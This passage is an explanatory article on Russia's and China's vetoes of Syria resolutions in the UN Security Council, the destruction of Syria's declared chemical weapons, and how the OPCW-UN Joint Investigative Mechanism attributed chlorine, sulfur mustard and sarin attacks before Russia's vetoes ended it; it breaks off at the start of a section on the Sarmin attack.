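# The Syria vetoes in the UN Security Council and the end of the chemical-weapons Joint Investigative Mechanism

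## What is the veto, and how did Syria's chemical weapons come before the Security Council?

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. Ten of its fifteen members are elected for two-year terms. The other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold permanent seats, and each can veto a decision by voting against it. Russia repeatedly used its veto to stop resolutions on Syria between 2011 and 2023, during the country's civil war and its aftermath, and China often joined it.

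Three of Russia's vetoes, in October and November 2017, ended the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team set up to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. China abstained each time. All fifteen Council members had voted to create the team two years earlier. The episode matters to anyone who wants an international body to check whether states keep an agreement, including people now proposing such bodies for artificial intelligence, because a state under suspicion, or its ally, may have a vote on whether the checks continue.

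### The voting rule

The veto comes from Article 27 of the UN Charter, which is reproduced in full on the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* page. Each Security Council member has one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes in favour, and all other decisions need nine "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A veto is therefore a permanent member's vote against a non-procedural draft that otherwise has the nine votes it needs.

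A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, although "concurring votes", read literally, seems to require all five to vote yes. The abstention only leaves the draft with one fewer possible vote towards the nine it needs. The Council has worked this way since its first months. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) traces the practice to April 1946, when the Soviet delegate noted that his "no" would defeat a draft about Spain, then abstained and let it pass. Dozens of similar abstentions followed. In 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in its advisory opinion on Namibia, reasoning that a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution can vote against it. In January 2020 four of the five abstained on resolution 2504, about aid to Syria, and the Council still adopted it.

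A draft can also fail without a veto. On 30 December 2014 Jordan put forward a text that set a deadline for ending the Israeli occupation of Palestinian territory. Eight members voted for it, two voted against and five abstained, according to the United Nations' *7354th meeting* (2014). The United States voted against, but its vote did not count as a veto because the draft was one vote short of the nine it needed to pass. The UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council 1946-2015* (2015) counts vetoes the same way. A permanent member that dislikes a draft therefore has a good reason to persuade elected members to abstain, because if enough do, the draft fails without a veto.

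Many draft resolutions on Syria failed because they received too few votes, so counting every defeated draft as a veto would overstate the number of vetoes. SCProcedure's *Draft resolutions not adopted since 1990 owing to insufficient votes* (2025) lists 31 drafts, of which eleven concern Syria. Russia sponsored ten of those eleven, one of them jointly with China. Both kinds of defeat happened on 8 October 2016, according to CTV News' *Rival Syria resolutions by West and Russia defeated at UN*. Russia vetoed a French draft demanding an immediate halt to the bombing of rebel-held Aleppo, and a rival Russian draft without that demand then received only four of the nine votes it needed.

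The veto does not apply to procedural votes. *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024), from the research organisation Security Council Report, gives examples that members have come to accept as procedural: adding an item to the agenda, convening or suspending a meeting, inviting someone to take part, and calling an emergency session of the General Assembly. In 1949 the Assembly had recommended a longer list that included establishing subsidiary organs. If the Council had followed that recommendation on Syria, one permanent member might not have been able to stop it from creating an investigative body. The Council treated its votes on the Mechanism as substantive, so the veto applied. Members can also disagree over whether a question is procedural, and a permanent member has sometimes used what diplomats call a "double veto", first blocking the procedural label and then the draft itself.

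### Ghouta

The first UN investigation of chemical weapons in the Syrian war began at the Syrian government's request. In March 2013 the government alleged that "armed terrorist groups" had fired a rocket at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, releasing a gas that killed 25 people. France and the United Kingdom asked for an investigation of that incident and two others. On 21 March, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up a mission under a power that the General Assembly had given him in 1987 and the Security Council had endorsed in 1988. This required no new Council vote, so no permanent member could veto it, but the team still needed Syria's agreement to enter the country. The inspectors, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, assembled in The Hague in early April and did not arrive in Syria until 18 August.

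Three days later, early on 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of suburbs around Damascus where the opposition held territory. They killed hundreds of people. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the United States put the toll at 1,400. Ban told the inspectors, who were already in Damascus preparing to visit other sites, to go to Ghouta instead.

The inspectors had seven and a half hours on the ground, during short ceasefires over three days, and a sniper fired on their convoy on the first day. According to the report that the United Nations (2013) released on 16 September, they interviewed more than fifty survivors, health workers and first responders, and took 30 environmental samples. Their doctors examined 36 survivors with signs of poisoning and took blood, urine and hair from 34 of them. The team sealed the samples, kept them in an inspector's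 possession, and handed them over at Rotterdam airport while Syrian representatives watched. Laboratories found sarin or its traces in most of the environmental samples, and nearly all of the survivors tested had been exposed to it. The inspectors called this "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin to three places in Ghouta.

They kept to their terms of reference, which were to "ascertain the facts" about the alleged use of chemical weapons, and did not say who fired the rockets.

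Most of what happened later depends on the difference between three jobs: verification, fact-finding and attribution. Verification means checking whether a party's declarations are true and whether it has met its obligations. For example, an inspector might visit a weapons plant on Syria's list and confirm that the equipment there is in pieces. Fact-finding means establishing whether someone used a chemical weapon, without saying who, as Sellström's team did in Ghouta. Attribution means identifying who was responsible, which for Ghouta would have meant naming the force that launched the rockets.

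In 2013, no international body had the job of determining who had used chemical weapons in Syria, so governments reached their own, opposing conclusions. Charbonneau and Nichols reported in *U.N. Confirms Sarin Used in Syria Attack; U.S., UK, France Blame Assad* that the United States, Britain and France took the UN findings as proof that Syrian government forces were responsible. Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

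The mission's final report, which Ban (2013) sent to the Council and the Assembly with *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General*, left the same room for argument. Member states had reported 16 incidents. The inspectors thought the information on seven of them was good enough to pursue, and concluded that chemical weapons had been used in five, including Ghouta. In three of those five (Khan al-Asal, Jobar and Ashrafiah Sahnaya), the Syrian government had itself reported the attack and listed its own soldiers among the casualties. A finding of use alone could therefore support either side's account of the war.

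### The deal and resolution 2118

After Ghouta, the United States and France prepared to bomb Syria. On 9 September a journalist asked John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, how Syria could avoid the strikes. Kerry said it could hand over all its chemical weapons within a week, but that it was not about to do so. Within hours Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, announced that Russia had suggested to Syria that it give up the weapons, and his Syrian counterpart welcomed the idea. Kerry and Lavrov then negotiated in Geneva and reached an agreement on 14 September, two days before the UN published its findings on Ghouta.

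The two countries' UN ambassadors circulated the text in *Letter dated 19 September 2013 from the Permanent Representatives* (Churkin and Power, 2013). It gave Syria a week to produce a full list of its weapons. By November, inspectors were to finish their first visits to declared sites and Syria was to destroy its production and mixing equipment. All chemical weapons material was to be eliminated in the first half of 2014. Also on 14 September, Syria deposited its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of these weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. The treaty took effect for Syria on 14 October, but Syria agreed to apply it at once.

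The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty. Its highest organ is the Conference of the States Parties, where every member state has one vote. The Conference elects a smaller Executive Council to supervise the work between its sessions, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors. Horner notes in *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms* that the Executive Council has 41 members and usually decides by consensus. When consensus fails, the Conference or the Council can decide a matter of substance by a two-thirds majority, and no state has a veto.

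On 27 September the Executive Council turned the Geneva agreement into a detailed decision, and that evening the Security Council made it binding on Syria in resolution 2118, by fifteen votes to none. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) has both texts. The inspection rights were unusually wide. Syria had to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered" access to any site, including sites it had not declared, and to anyone the OPCW had grounds to think important. If the Director-General reported a delay, the Executive Council had to meet within 24 hours and consider taking the matter to the Security Council.

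The enforcement clause was weaker than it looked. In paragraph 21, the Council decided to "impose measures under Chapter VII", the part of the Charter that allows sanctions and military force, if Syria failed to comply or anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. Kerry told the Council that non-compliance would lead to such measures. At the same meeting, Lavrov stressed that the Council had not passed the text under Chapter VII and that the text did not allow coercive measures. He added that violations must be "100 per cent proven".

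Lavrov's reading was the one that fitted the voting rule. Paragraph 21 specified no sanctions and had no automatic effect, so the Council would have to adopt another resolution to impose any measures, and Russia could veto that resolution. If the violation was an attack, his demand for proof would also be hard to meet, because the Council had not assigned anyone to establish who carried it out.

### What Syria gave up

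Syria declared 23 chemical weapons sites. American and Russian negotiators had estimated its stockpile at about 1,000 tons of agent. According to *Syria's CW declaration*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, the declared stockpile was a third larger, which puts it at roughly 1,300 tons.

Inspectors started work on 1 October 2013. By the end of the month they had visited 21 of the 23 sites. Fighting made the remaining two too dangerous to visit, but Syria had moved their equipment to places inspectors could reach. On 31 October, a day ahead of the deadline, the OPCW announced that Syria had destroyed all its declared equipment for producing, mixing and filling chemical weapons.

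The plan was to ship the most dangerous chemicals out of Syria by the end of 2013 and nearly all the rest by early February 2014, but the last declared chemicals did not leave until 23 June. No state had wanted to take the worst material onto its territory, so the United States neutralised 600 metric tons of it at sea on the cargo ship *Cape Ray*, in 42 days, finishing by 18 August. In early September the head of the joint UN-OPCW mission told the Security Council that 96 per cent of the declared stockpile no longer existed and that twelve production facilities still had to be destroyed. In January 2016 the OPCW reported that the last declared chemicals had been destroyed.

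This was an achievement for verification during a civil war. But the percentages refer only to what Syria had declared, and its declaration was incomplete.

### Chlorine and the Fact-Finding Mission

While ships were still collecting the stockpile, there were reports of chlorine attacks. Chlorine is an industrial chemical used to treat water, among other things, and the disarmament deal did not require Syria to surrender it, but using it as a weapon still breaks the Convention.

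On 29 April 2014 Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's Director-General, announced a Fact-Finding Mission to look into the reports, and the Syrian government agreed to it. The team's first field trip, on 27 May, was to Kafr Zita, an opposition-held town in Hama province. A roadside bomb hit the lead vehicle, gunmen fired on another, and armed men held some of the team for a while. After that the investigators worked from a distance, and in August and September they interviewed 37 witnesses in a safe place outside Syria about attacks on Kafr Zita and two villages in Idlib province, Talmenes and Al-Tamanah. Kafr Zita alone was attacked 14 times between April and the end of August.

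The team reported in December that chlorine attacks had killed 13 people in the three places, and that the chlorine had come in barrel bombs dropped from helicopters. Western governments pointed out that only the Syrian government flew helicopters in this war. The investigators could not assign responsibility themselves, because their mandate covered only whether an attack had taken place and with what chemical.

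More reports of chlorine attacks came from Idlib between March and May 2015, and the OPCW sent investigators to look into those too. By then, more than a year and a half had passed since the Security Council promised, in resolution 2118, to take measures against any use of chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW had confirmed such use, but neither it nor the UN had authorized anyone to name the attacker.

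## Which Syria resolutions did Russia and China veto, and why?

Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria between October 2011 and July 2023. China joined it in ten of those vetoes, four of them by mid-2015, and abstained on the other eight drafts. The dates, tallies and vetoing states below come from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). The draft numbers come from the UN's veto list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, which matches SCProcedure's on who cast each veto.

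| Date | Draft | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Vetoed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Oct 2011 | S/2011/612 | Condemning the crackdown on protesters | 9–2–4 | Russia, China |
| 4 Feb 2012 | S/2012/77 | Arab League peace plan | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 19 July 2012 | S/2012/538 | Observer mission and threat of sanctions | 11–2–2 | Russia, China |
| 22 May 2014 | S/2014/348 | Referral to the International Criminal Court | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
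| 8 Oct 2016 | S/2016/846 | End to the bombing of Aleppo | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 5 Dec 2016 | S/2016/1026 | Seven-day truce in Aleppo | 11–3–1 | Russia, China |
| 28 Feb 2017 | S/2017/172 | Sanctions over chemical weapons | 9–3–3 | Russia, China |
| 12 Apr 2017 | S/2017/315 | Khan Shaykhun chemical attack | 10–2–3 | Russia |
| 24 Oct 2017 | S/2017/884 | Renewal of the Mechanism | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 16 Nov 2017 | S/2017/962 | Renewal of the Mechanism | 11–2–2 | Russia |
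| 17 Nov 2017 | S/2017/970 | Short extension of the Mechanism | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 10 Apr 2018 | S/2018/321 | New attribution body | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 19 Sept 2019 | S/2019/756 | Truce in Idlib | 12–2–1 | Russia, China |
| 20 Dec 2019 | S/2019/961 | Cross-border aid | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 7 July 2020 | S/2020/654 | Cross-border aid | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 10 July 2020 | S/2020/667 | Cross-border aid | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
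| 8 July 2022 | S/2022/538 | Cross-border aid | 13–1–1 | Russia |
| 11 July 2023 | S/2023/506 | Cross-border aid | 13–1–1 | Russia |

Syria accounts for a large share of both countries' vetoes. By September 2025, Russia had cast 41 vetoes since the end of the Soviet Union. The People's Republic of China had cast 20 since it took over China's seat in 1971, half of them on Syria.

The first three drafts condemned the Syrian government or pressed it to carry out a peace plan, and the fourth, in 2014, would have referred the war to the International Criminal Court. Three later drafts called for a halt to fighting, two in Aleppo and one in Idlib. Six others dealt with chemical weapons and five with cross-border aid, which is UN relief brought in from neighbouring states without the Syrian government's consent. China vetoed the first four drafts and three of the five on aid, but only one of the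 six on chemical weapons.

### Libya and the first three vetoes

In March 2011 the Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya. Russia and China abstained, and NATO then bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces for months while rebels overthrew him. Both governments concluded that Western states had used the civilian-protection mandate to change the regime.

This delayed action on Syria before anyone cast a veto. About six weeks into the Syrian protests, the Council could not agree on even a statement condemning the crackdown. A Russian envoy warned that the "real threat to regional security" could come from outside interference (MaltaToday, *EU push for UN Syria condemnation fails*). In August, a UN diplomat said Russia and China expected Western countries to misinterpret any resolution against Syria and then take military action (Deen, 2011, *Libya Paralyses Security Council on Syria*).

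Britain, France, Germany and Portugal wanted an arms embargo and other sanctions. CBS News reported that they weakened their draft after Russia, China, India, South Africa and Brazil objected, citing Libya. Russia and China still vetoed it on 4 October, although it condemned "grave and systematic human rights violations" and only warned of possible measures later. The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria* (2011) reported President Dmitry Medvedev's complaint that the sponsors had refused to add a Russian clause excluding foreign military interference, and so had not ruled out "a repetition of the Libyan scenario". Analysts interviewed for Oliphant's *Kremlin Not Hardening Policy With Syria Veto* (2011) did not see a general turn against the West. Russia had recently supported new sanctions on Iran.

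The Libya argument had real support at this point. India, South Africa and Brazil abstained in October, as did Lebanon, and the draft got exactly nine votes, the minimum for adoption without a veto.

Four months later, in February 2012, Morocco put forward a draft backing an Arab League plan, under which the Syrian government would stop the violence, release detainees, pull its forces out of the cities and allow peaceful demonstrations. The draft contained no sanctions or arms embargo. Only Russia and China voted against it. India and South Africa now voted yes, and India's ambassador pointed out that the draft did not call for a military option.

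The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012) records their reasons. Vitaly Churkin, the Russian ambassador, called the text "unbalanced" because it had no proposal to end attacks by armed groups, and accused influential states of working for regime change. Li Baodong of China said that the Council must respect Syria's sovereignty and that "undue emphasis" on pressuring its government would complicate matters. But the draft demanded that all parties stop fighting and condemned "all violence, irrespective of where it comes from". Susan Rice, the US ambassador, said that at least one of the two vetoing countries was still delivering weapons to Assad. Two governments that had shared the worry about Libya now considered the text safe, so that worry alone does not explain this veto.

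The July 2012 draft gave Russia and China more to object to. In April the Council had sent up to 300 unarmed observers to monitor a ceasefire, and their mandate was about to expire. The Western draft extended it by 45 days, but invoked Chapter VII and gave the Syrian government ten days to stop using heavy weapons in towns or face sanctions. Churkin said these terms opened a path to military intervention. Britain's ambassador, Mark Lyall Grant, called the argument "irrational", and Guatemala's representative explained that the measures fell under Article 41 of the Charter, which excludes armed force. Pakistan, which abstained, thought the sponsors should have left out Chapter VII to save the observer mission.

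The Western side was right that no government could have cited this draft as legal authority to bomb Syria. Russia feared that a government would use it as a pretext, but a veto gives little protection against that. A year later, the United States and France prepared to strike Syria without any Council resolution.

Russia and China instead asked for a technical rollover of the observers' mandate, which would extend it without changing its terms, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012). Five years later, Russia vetoed Japan's proposal for a short rollover of the Mechanism's mandate.

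### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity. Syria had not joined it, so the court needed a referral from the Security Council to take up crimes by Syrians in Syria. In May 2014, France proposed a draft resolution to make that referral, and more than 60 countries sponsored it. The draft covered crimes by all sides, including the jihadist groups that Russia wanted the Council to condemn, so it was harder to call one-sided.

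Russia and China relied mainly on other arguments, set out in the record of the UN Security Council's *7180th meeting* (2014). Churkin said that the Council's referral of Libya in 2011 had "added fuel to the flames of conflict" and that the court had ignored civilians killed by NATO bombing. He also accused the United States of hypocrisy, since it had never joined the court and had insisted that the draft exempt its own citizens. Wang Min of China said that his country had always had reservations about the Council referring particular countries to the court, and that a referral now would damage the peace talks. Gérard Araud, the French ambassador, answered that there was no peace process.

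Some of these objections had merit. Argentina and Chad voted for the draft but criticised its exemptions. John Quigley, an emeritus professor of international law at Ohio State University, said practical problems with the referral gave Russia and China some arguments (Inter Press Service, *U.N. Reaches Dead End in Resolving Syrian Crisis*, 2014).

China's objection on principle fits its earlier votes less well. Araud noted that nobody had voted against referring Darfur in 2005 or Libya in 2011. China's refusal to let a referral through after the Libyan war is some evidence that the war did change its position, although Syria may simply have mattered more to China, or to Russia.

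### Aleppo

By October 2016 Russian aircraft were bombing rebel-held eastern Aleppo alongside the Syrian air force. The UN's humanitarian chief estimated that 275,000 civilians were trapped there. France and Spain proposed that the Council demand an end to all bombing and military flights over the city, so Russia was now voting on its own military campaign as well as Syria's.

Churkin himself said that the Council had never before asked a permanent member to vote for a resolution on its own conduct without its prior consent, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Two Draft Resolutions on Syria*. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Russia voted no.

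China abstained, the first time it had not joined a Russian veto on Syria. But its ambassador, Liu Jieyi, said parts of the draft did not fully respect Syria's sovereignty.

In December, Egypt, New Zealand and Spain proposed a milder text calling for a seven-day truce in Aleppo to let aid in. New Zealand's ambassador said the sponsors had accepted more changes from Russia than from any other delegation. The UN Security Council's *7825th meeting* (2016) records Churkin's reasons for voting against the draft. He said that fighters had used every previous pause to resupply, and that Russia and the United States were about to discuss a full withdrawal of fighters from the city. He also complained that the sponsors had not given members the customary 24 hours between the final text and the vote. The US representative dismissed talk of an imminent deal as "a made-up alibi".

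This time China joined Russia in vetoing the draft, which called for a week's truce. It had not vetoed the October draft, although grounding a state's aircraft over its own city intrudes further on sovereignty than a truce does. Respect for sovereignty may have influenced China, but it does not explain why China vetoed only the second draft.

### The two vetoes of early 2017

By the end of 2016, the Mechanism had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015. France and Britain then asked the Council to take the measures it had promised in resolution 2118.

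The sanctions they proposed were fairly narrow. Their draft would have banned helicopter sales to the Syrian government, because the Mechanism had found that helicopters dropped the chlorine. According to UNIAN's *Russia, China block UN sanctions on Syria over gas attacks*, it would also have frozen the assets of eleven military commanders and officials and banned them from travelling. The draft also listed ten companies and other entities. A committee and a panel of experts would have overseen the sanctions.

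Russia circulated its own draft in January 2017. Security Council Report's *Draft Resolution Imposing Sanctions Regarding the Use and Production of Chemical Weapons* (2017) describes it as a text outside Chapter VII that emphasised the use of chemical weapons by armed groups. The sponsors of the sanctions draft added some of Russia's language but kept the sanctions, and Russia and China vetoed the revised draft on 28 February. It received nine votes in favour, the minimum needed to pass without a veto. Bolivia also voted against, while Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained.

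Vladimir Safronkov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said the Mechanism's conclusions "lack convincing evidence that could serve as grounds for accusations", as Sputnik News' *UNSC Draft Resolution on Syria Sanctions Based on Biased Data* (2017) reported. This matched Lavrov's 2013 demand for complete proof. Liu Jieyi instead said that investigations were still under way and that it was "too early to reach a final conclusion", according to *Russia, China veto UN resolution on Syria sanctions*.

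Five weeks later, on 4 April, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town in Idlib province. Britain, France and the United States proposed a resolution that condemned the attack and called on Syria to give investigators its flight logs for that day and access to its air bases. Russia vetoed it on 12 April. Safronkov objected mainly that the draft named the guilty party before any independent investigation.

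In February, Russia rejected a text based on completed findings because it thought the evidence weak, and in April it rejected another because there were no findings yet. A government could sincerely hold both positions, but together they meant that the Council could act only after an investigation that Russia accepted. That autumn, Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigating body.

China abstained in April and on each later vote about the Mechanism, although Liu had said in February that it wanted investigators to finish their work. If so, one would expect it to have voted to keep them in place.

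### Protecting an ally

Human rights organisations explained the vetoes more simply. After the February 2017 vote, Sherine Tadros of Amnesty International said that Russia used its veto to ensure that "its ally, the Syrian government, evades consequences" for its crimes (*Russia and China's abusive use of veto "shameful"*, 2017).

This explanation fits all 18 Russian vetoes. Each draft would have condemned the Syrian government, punished or investigated it, interrupted its military campaign, or brought aid into the country without its consent. The Libya argument fits far fewer, because it is hard to see how a short extension for a team of investigators, or permission for aid lorries to cross a border, could have been used to justify air strikes.

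The votes alone do not establish the motive, because a government that sincerely opposed all outside pressure on sovereign states would have cast most of the same ones. In 2011, fear of another Libya and concern for Assad were both reasons to veto. But Russia kept vetoing after the drafts no longer risked a Libyan-style mandate, so protecting Assad's government, and from 2015 Russia's own campaign in Syria, better explains the later vetoes.

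It explains China's votes less well. China had no forces in the war and said repeatedly that it had no interest of its own in Syria. It opposed sanctions, threats of sanctions and the court referral every time, which is consistent with a general dislike of coercing governments. Its vetoes on the Aleppo truce and on aid are harder to explain that way. Because Russia's vote was enough to defeat a draft, China could abstain and keep its distance from the defence of chemical attacks without changing the result.

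### What the Council did adopt

Russia could have vetoed more resolutions on Syria than it did, which suggests that keeping the Council away from Damascus was not its only aim. It voted for the observer mission in April 2012 and for the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons in 2013. In 2014 the Council adopted resolution 2139 on humanitarian access, which Churkin cited as an example of what the five permanent members could do when they agreed. In August 2015 all fifteen members voted for resolution 2235, which created the Mechanism. Resolution 2254, adopted that December, set out a path to a negotiated political transition, and resolution 2268 endorsed a nationwide cessation of hostilities in February 2016.

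Security Council Report noted in 2017 that Russia had been crucial to Council action on chemical weapons in Syria, even though it repeatedly opposed punishing the government. For several years Russia accepted obligations on Syria, and even investigators who might blame the government, as long as no penalty followed. It could therefore accept resolution 2235, which created the Mechanism but did not punish anyone. Once the Mechanism had found the Syrian government responsible for attacks, its reports became the basis for proposed sanctions, and Russia had a reason to oppose the Mechanism itself.

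### Drafts that never came to a vote

The figure of 18 leaves out every proposal that its supporters dropped because they expected a veto. For three years, this fear kept Council members from proposing to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court. Samantha Power, then the US ambassador, said in May 2014 that the Council had held meeting after meeting on accountability in Syria, but nobody had put forward a referral "because we were afraid that it would be vetoed".

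The prospect of a veto also changed the drafts that did reach a vote, including two that Russia vetoed anyway. By October 2011, the first no longer included the sanctions that European governments had wanted. The second, a French and Spanish draft on Aleppo in 2016, lost a reference to the Mechanism during negotiations, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Resolution Demanding an End to Military Flights over Aleppo* (2016).

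Sponsors could also increase the number of vetoes by forcing a vote they knew they would lose. Araud said in July 2012 that the Western states had done this because they "could not be accomplices to false diplomatic action and paralysis". Churkin said the sponsors of the October 2016 draft had meant to cause a Russian veto.

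## How did the Joint Investigative Mechanism assign responsibility?

The Security Council created the Mechanism on 7 August 2015, when it adopted resolution 2235 by fifteen votes to none. The United States introduced the draft, and Britain, France, Jordan, Lithuania, Malaysia, New Zealand and Spain co-sponsored it. Russia was not a sponsor, but AP (2015) reported that American and Russian diplomats had done most of the negotiating.

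The members who voted yes did not all expect the same culprit. At the UN Security Council's *7501st meeting* (2015), the French representative repeated the Western argument that the use of helicopters pointed to the Syrian government. Venezuela's representative linked chemical weapons to foreign-funded terrorist groups. Churkin said that the question of who had used chlorine "remains unanswered".

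### The mandate and the staff

In *Resolution 2235 (2015)*, the Council asked for a body that would identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", any individuals, groups or governments that had carried out, organised, sponsored or otherwise been involved in chemical attacks in Syria. The Council set up the Mechanism for one year, after which it would cease to exist unless the Council extended it.

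The Mechanism could investigate an incident only after the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had determined that it involved, or likely involved, the use of a chemical weapon. It had to pass evidence about any other incident to the Mission. Between December 2015 and August 2016, governments sent the Mechanism dozens of new allegations, including 41 of chlorine and 13 of sarin, but it could not investigate them until the Mission had reported.

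A three-member Leadership Panel ran the Mechanism. Virginia Gamba of Argentina headed it, Adrian Neritani of Albania handled the political side, and Eberhard Schanze of Germany handled the investigations. At full strength, the Mechanism had a core staff of 22 professionals from 16 countries, including the panel, and seven consultants. The investigators worked in The Hague, the political and support staff in New York, and one liaison officer in Damascus. The UN's regular budget paid the staff from January 2016, and twelve governments contributed money for other costs.

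The Mechanism took three months to begin full operations, on 13 November 2015, and spent the winter reviewing the Fact-Finding Mission's files. It opened its case-by-case investigations on 1 March 2016 and stopped adding evidence to the case files on 10 August. Its first four attributions therefore came mostly from about five months of work.

### From a confirmed attack to a finding

According to the Mechanism's *Third report* (2016), investigators listed the incidents that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed and ranked them by severity, by the type of munition and its means of delivery, and by how much information existed. Of the nine they chose, eight involved chlorine or a similar substance and one involved sulfur mustard, a blistering agent. They accepted the Fact-Finding Mission's material "as is", without checking the honesty of its sources or the soundness of its methods, so any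 mistake in it could carry over into their own work.

For each case, the investigators collected the competing accounts, including the Syrian government's, and tried to establish the date and time, the weather, the place of impact, the munition, how it was delivered, the damage, and the medical effects. They ruled out any account that could not fit these facts.

Witnesses had to come forward willingly, and the Mechanism did not pay them. Investigators tried to detect circular reporting, in which several sources seem to confirm one another but are all repeating the same original source. This was a risk because most information about craters and munitions came from first responders, medical staff and monitoring groups, and other people who had seen the evidence were hard to find.

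Physical evidence was weaker than in Ghouta, where inspectors had taken their own samples within days. Fighting kept the Mechanism's staff from visiting the scene of any of the nine attacks. Other people had collected the samples, often without a documented chain of custody. In most cases the munition remnants had been removed from the crater before anyone photographed them, and in some cases remnants seemed to have come from somewhere else. The investigators therefore relied heavily on more than 450 videos and 950 photographs. Four outside forensic and defence institutes checked the most important images for signs of editing and matched them to satellite pictures.

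The World Meteorological Organization supplied wind and temperature estimates, which helped test where a gas cloud could have gone. It had few weather stations in Syria and relied mostly on forecasts, so its wind figures were reasonable only as hourly averages.

Flight records would have settled a good deal, but the Mechanism could not force Syria to provide them, even though Resolution 2235 obliged it to give full access to places, people and materials. The government said it had no flight plans for the helicopter operations in question. But in October 2016, in long comments to the Council on the third report, it mentioned that a Syrian national committee had reviewed the flight plans for some of the areas under investigation. The Panel asked which units had supplied the plans and had received no answer by February 2017, according to the Mechanism's *Fifth report* (2017). The investigators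 relied on witnesses and other sources they did not name for flight times.

### Three levels of evidence

The Panel decided each case by consensus. In the Mechanism's *First report* (2016) it defined three levels of evidence that could support a finding:

- Overwhelming evidence was "highly convincing evidence to support a finding".
- Substantial evidence was "very solid evidence to support a finding".
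- Sufficient evidence was evidence "of a credible and reliable nature" that allowed the Mechanism to find that a party was involved in using chemicals as weapons.

If the evidence fell short of the third level, the Panel said so and blamed nobody.

These definitions are loose. They contain no probabilities, "highly convincing" is hard to distinguish from "very solid", and the definition of the lowest level, "sufficient", is nearly circular. The Panel described its evidence or information as "sufficient" for all six of its attributions. Its second head, Edmond Mulet, defended the last two to the Council in the same terms in November 2017 (SCM's *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017)). The Mechanism was not a court and could not establish criminal guilt. But its standard was also well short of the "100 per cent" proof that Lavrov had demanded in 2013,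 which investigators were never likely to provide without access to the scene or the flight records.

### The six attributions

The Panel blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held much of eastern Syria, for two.

| Date | Place | Agent | Party blamed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2014 | Talmenes, Idlib | Chlorine | Syrian government | Witnesses saw a helicopter; damage did not fit the ground-launched rocket the government described |
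| 16 March 2015 | Qmenas, Idlib | Chlorine | Syrian government | Crater fitted a drop from high altitude; witnesses smelled gas at once; damaged plants |
| 16 March 2015 | Sarmin, Idlib | Chlorine | Syrian government | Remnants inside a house; helicopter heard overhead; laboratory results |
| 21 August 2015 | Marea, Aleppo | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | Shells came from the direction of ground held by Islamic State |
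| 15–16 September 2016 | Umm Hawsh, Aleppo | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | Short range and direction of the mortar shells |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun, Idlib | Sarin | Syrian government | Crater, aircraft activity and chemistry of the sarin |

The chlorine findings share the inference that if a helicopter dropped the device, the Syrian armed forces must have been flying it. Opposition groups had captured 15 helicopters at the Taftanaz airbase, and the government said that nine could still fly. But the Panel found no evidence that any group was flying one at the time of the attacks. Helicopters need spare parts and trained mechanics, and Syrian air defences would very probably have spotted or shot down an opposition aircraft. The government had good reason to document such flights but supplied no information about any.

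The Panel checked the opposition's evidence and rejected some of it. Residents of Talmenes reported two impact sites. At one, analysts concluded that the crater probably came from 5 to 10 kilograms of buried explosive, and that the dead animals filmed beside it looked too clean to have been there during the explosion. The Panel discarded that site and relied on the other. People who may have staged one site could also have tampered with the second, but the government's account of the second site was less credible. The government blamed a rocket whose warhead would have flattened the house, and said that the owner had died in the attack, although the Fact-Finding Mission interviewed him months later.

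The Mechanism reached both findings against Islamic State by elimination. At Umm Hawsh, where the group was fighting the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces, the mortars had a range of only one to two kilometres, so only those two forces were close enough to have fired them. The shells came from the side where Islamic State had its positions, according to the Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017). For Marea, the Panel concluded that only Islamic State had the ability, motive and means. Investigators had repeatedly asked for victims' clothing and samples but received none, and they could not establish where the mustard had come from. The evidence against Islamic State at Marea was no stronger than the evidence against the Syrian government at Sarmin, so a country that accepted the Marea finding would struggle to reject the Sarmin finding on grounds of method.

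### Sarmin, 16 March 2015

Sarmin was an opposition-held town near the front line in Idlib province. In April 2015 a doctor from the town told Council members in a closed meeting how he had failed to revive three siblings aged one to three after an attack the month before.

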